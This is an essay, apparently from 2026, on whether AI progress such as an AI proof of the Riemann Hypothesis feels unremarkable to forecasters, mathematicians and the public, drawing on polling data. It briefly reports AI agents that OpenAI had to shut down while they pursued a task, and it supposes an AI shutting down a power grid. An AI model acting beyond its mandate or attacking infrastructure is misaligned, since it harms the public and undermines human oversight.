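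Days after the news broke, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also gives the view of Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson pointed out that the agents had been pursuing a task people gave them, and that OpenAI had managed to shut them down. He would want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself before he used the word "singularity".

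The two men agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what it meant. Such disputes are likely under Altman's version of the singularity because there is no moment when life stops looking normal. People who think it has begun can cite almost any new ability as evidence, and those who disagree can cite almost any ordinary day.

The Riemann proof was a better candidate. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared it to a canary in a coal mine. A canary provides evidence, but his 2017 claim was about agreement, which the proof did not produce. Some people changed their forecasts sharply, while others saw a triumph in one subject where results are unusually easy to check.

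His claim is hard to disprove because someone will always disagree. A fairer test is whether enough people agree to act. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. No single alarm led them to this view, which fits Grace's reply. But the people in charge disagreed with each other. Several heads of AI companies wanted to slow down, while President Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

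### Who noticed what in 2026

People inside the AI companies noticed a great deal of change but had trouble measuring it. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in their own productivity, yet McCandlish, the company's co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. People close to a change can misjudge even its direction. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed developers down by about 20%, but the developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

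Many professional forecasters were startled, although they follow AI more closely than almost anyone and, by the two-observer argument, should have been the hardest to startle. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones describes a similar change of mood across the small AI safety community, and some sceptics partly changed their minds. Others were unmoved. One sceptic said the report was "missing too much", and OpenAI's more modest figures, published two weeks later, encouraged the doubters.

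The mathematics results surprised forecasters more. As late as July, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the 2040s. Claude, when asked, put the chance of one within about 40 days at 0.05%. Within days of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low. A few people had expected a proof soon. One man won $200 on a bet from December 2024 that one would arrive by the end of 2026.

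Forecasters were surprised because events departed from the path they expected, and the size of the last step mattered little. A large step can also cause little surprise if people expect it. In December 2024 Yudkowsky advised people to imagine that an AI had just proved the Riemann Hypothesis and to feel the shock then, since the news was bound to come. Mowshowitz reports that when the news came, he felt only "a small lurch". He was calm because he had already accepted that something like this would happen, so a muted reaction does not always mean that someone has failed to see an event's importance.

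Mathematicians found it hard to treat the news as routine. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described "some kind of out-of-body experience" in which he heard himself say that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved, according to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. IBTimes Australia reports that James Maynard was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Alpöge himself wrote of losing a guiding light and of a dawn across science.

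One reason for the difference is that mathematicians can measure progress against problems that don't change, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, which had stayed the same since 1859. People's standard for good writing rises with each model, and they soon forget how badly chatbots wrote in 2023, so the latest improvement can look small to them.

Most chatbot users have no such landmark. Searching for information is the most common use in Pew's survey, mentioned by 42% of adults, and older models were already fairly good at it. If a model answers 95% of someone's questions well, even a perfect successor would improve only one answer in twenty. That person could use AI every day and see almost none of the progress in mathematics or programming.

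The wider public has noticed AI. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who have heard or read a lot about it has nearly doubled since 2022. Elsewhere the figure ranges from more than half of adults in Japan and Germany to 4% in Bangladesh. But the best long-running American survey shows little sign that people have noticed AI improving faster. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), gives the percentage of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. Each party's figure includes independents who lean toward it.

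| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and then stayed flat for three years, while AI went from GPT-4 to models that could work for many hours at a time. Over those three years, Democrats grew more worried and Republicans less so, which suggests that politics influenced concern more than the models did. The flat overall trend may therefore not reflect Altman's pattern of initial shock followed by habit. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 also kept rising and reached 55%.

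Questions about speed give a similar result. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. In late September, after the Hugging Face breach and calls from AI companies for a slowdown, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The polls aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's sample chose none of the three answers, while almost everyone in the later poll chose one. Still, there is no sign that the summer's events changed many minds.

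When people say AI is moving "too fast", that may also have little to do with what it can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worried that self-driving trucks would take his job and brought up the film *Terminator*. He could have said both things without knowing anything about recent models.

In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Half said AI was good for them personally, but 57% thought it was bad for society. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same split over jobs. More people expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, but thought it would reduce the number of jobs overall. Most people's own contact with AI seems to be mild,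 and they worry mainly about what it might do next.

All these polls came before METR's November report and the Riemann proof, so they can't show whether people who don't follow AI heard about either. The report appeared two days after the midterm elections, when most news was about the results.

### Whether "unremarkable" describes the change or the observer

In November 2026 the same proof gave Kontorovich an out-of-body experience and Mowshowitz a small lurch. The difference must lie in the people. Kontorovich had spent his career around the problem, and Mowshowitz had been expecting such news for two years. Many chatbot users would have noticed nothing new the next morning.

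Whether the change seems unremarkable therefore depends mostly on how often people look at AI, what they compare it with, what they expected and whether they use it for anything hard. Altman is probably right that many people will find much of the change ordinary while it is happening. He is less convincing when he treats this as a sign that the change is manageable, because people can get used to something without understanding it or being able to control it.

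Some effects would be remarkable to anyone. People who lost their jobs to AI would notice, and so would people in a country whose power grid an AI had shut down, even if the last improvement in AI was small. If AI reached superintelligence before it had many effects of this kind, people could live through most of the change without finding it remarkable, and then notice all at once.
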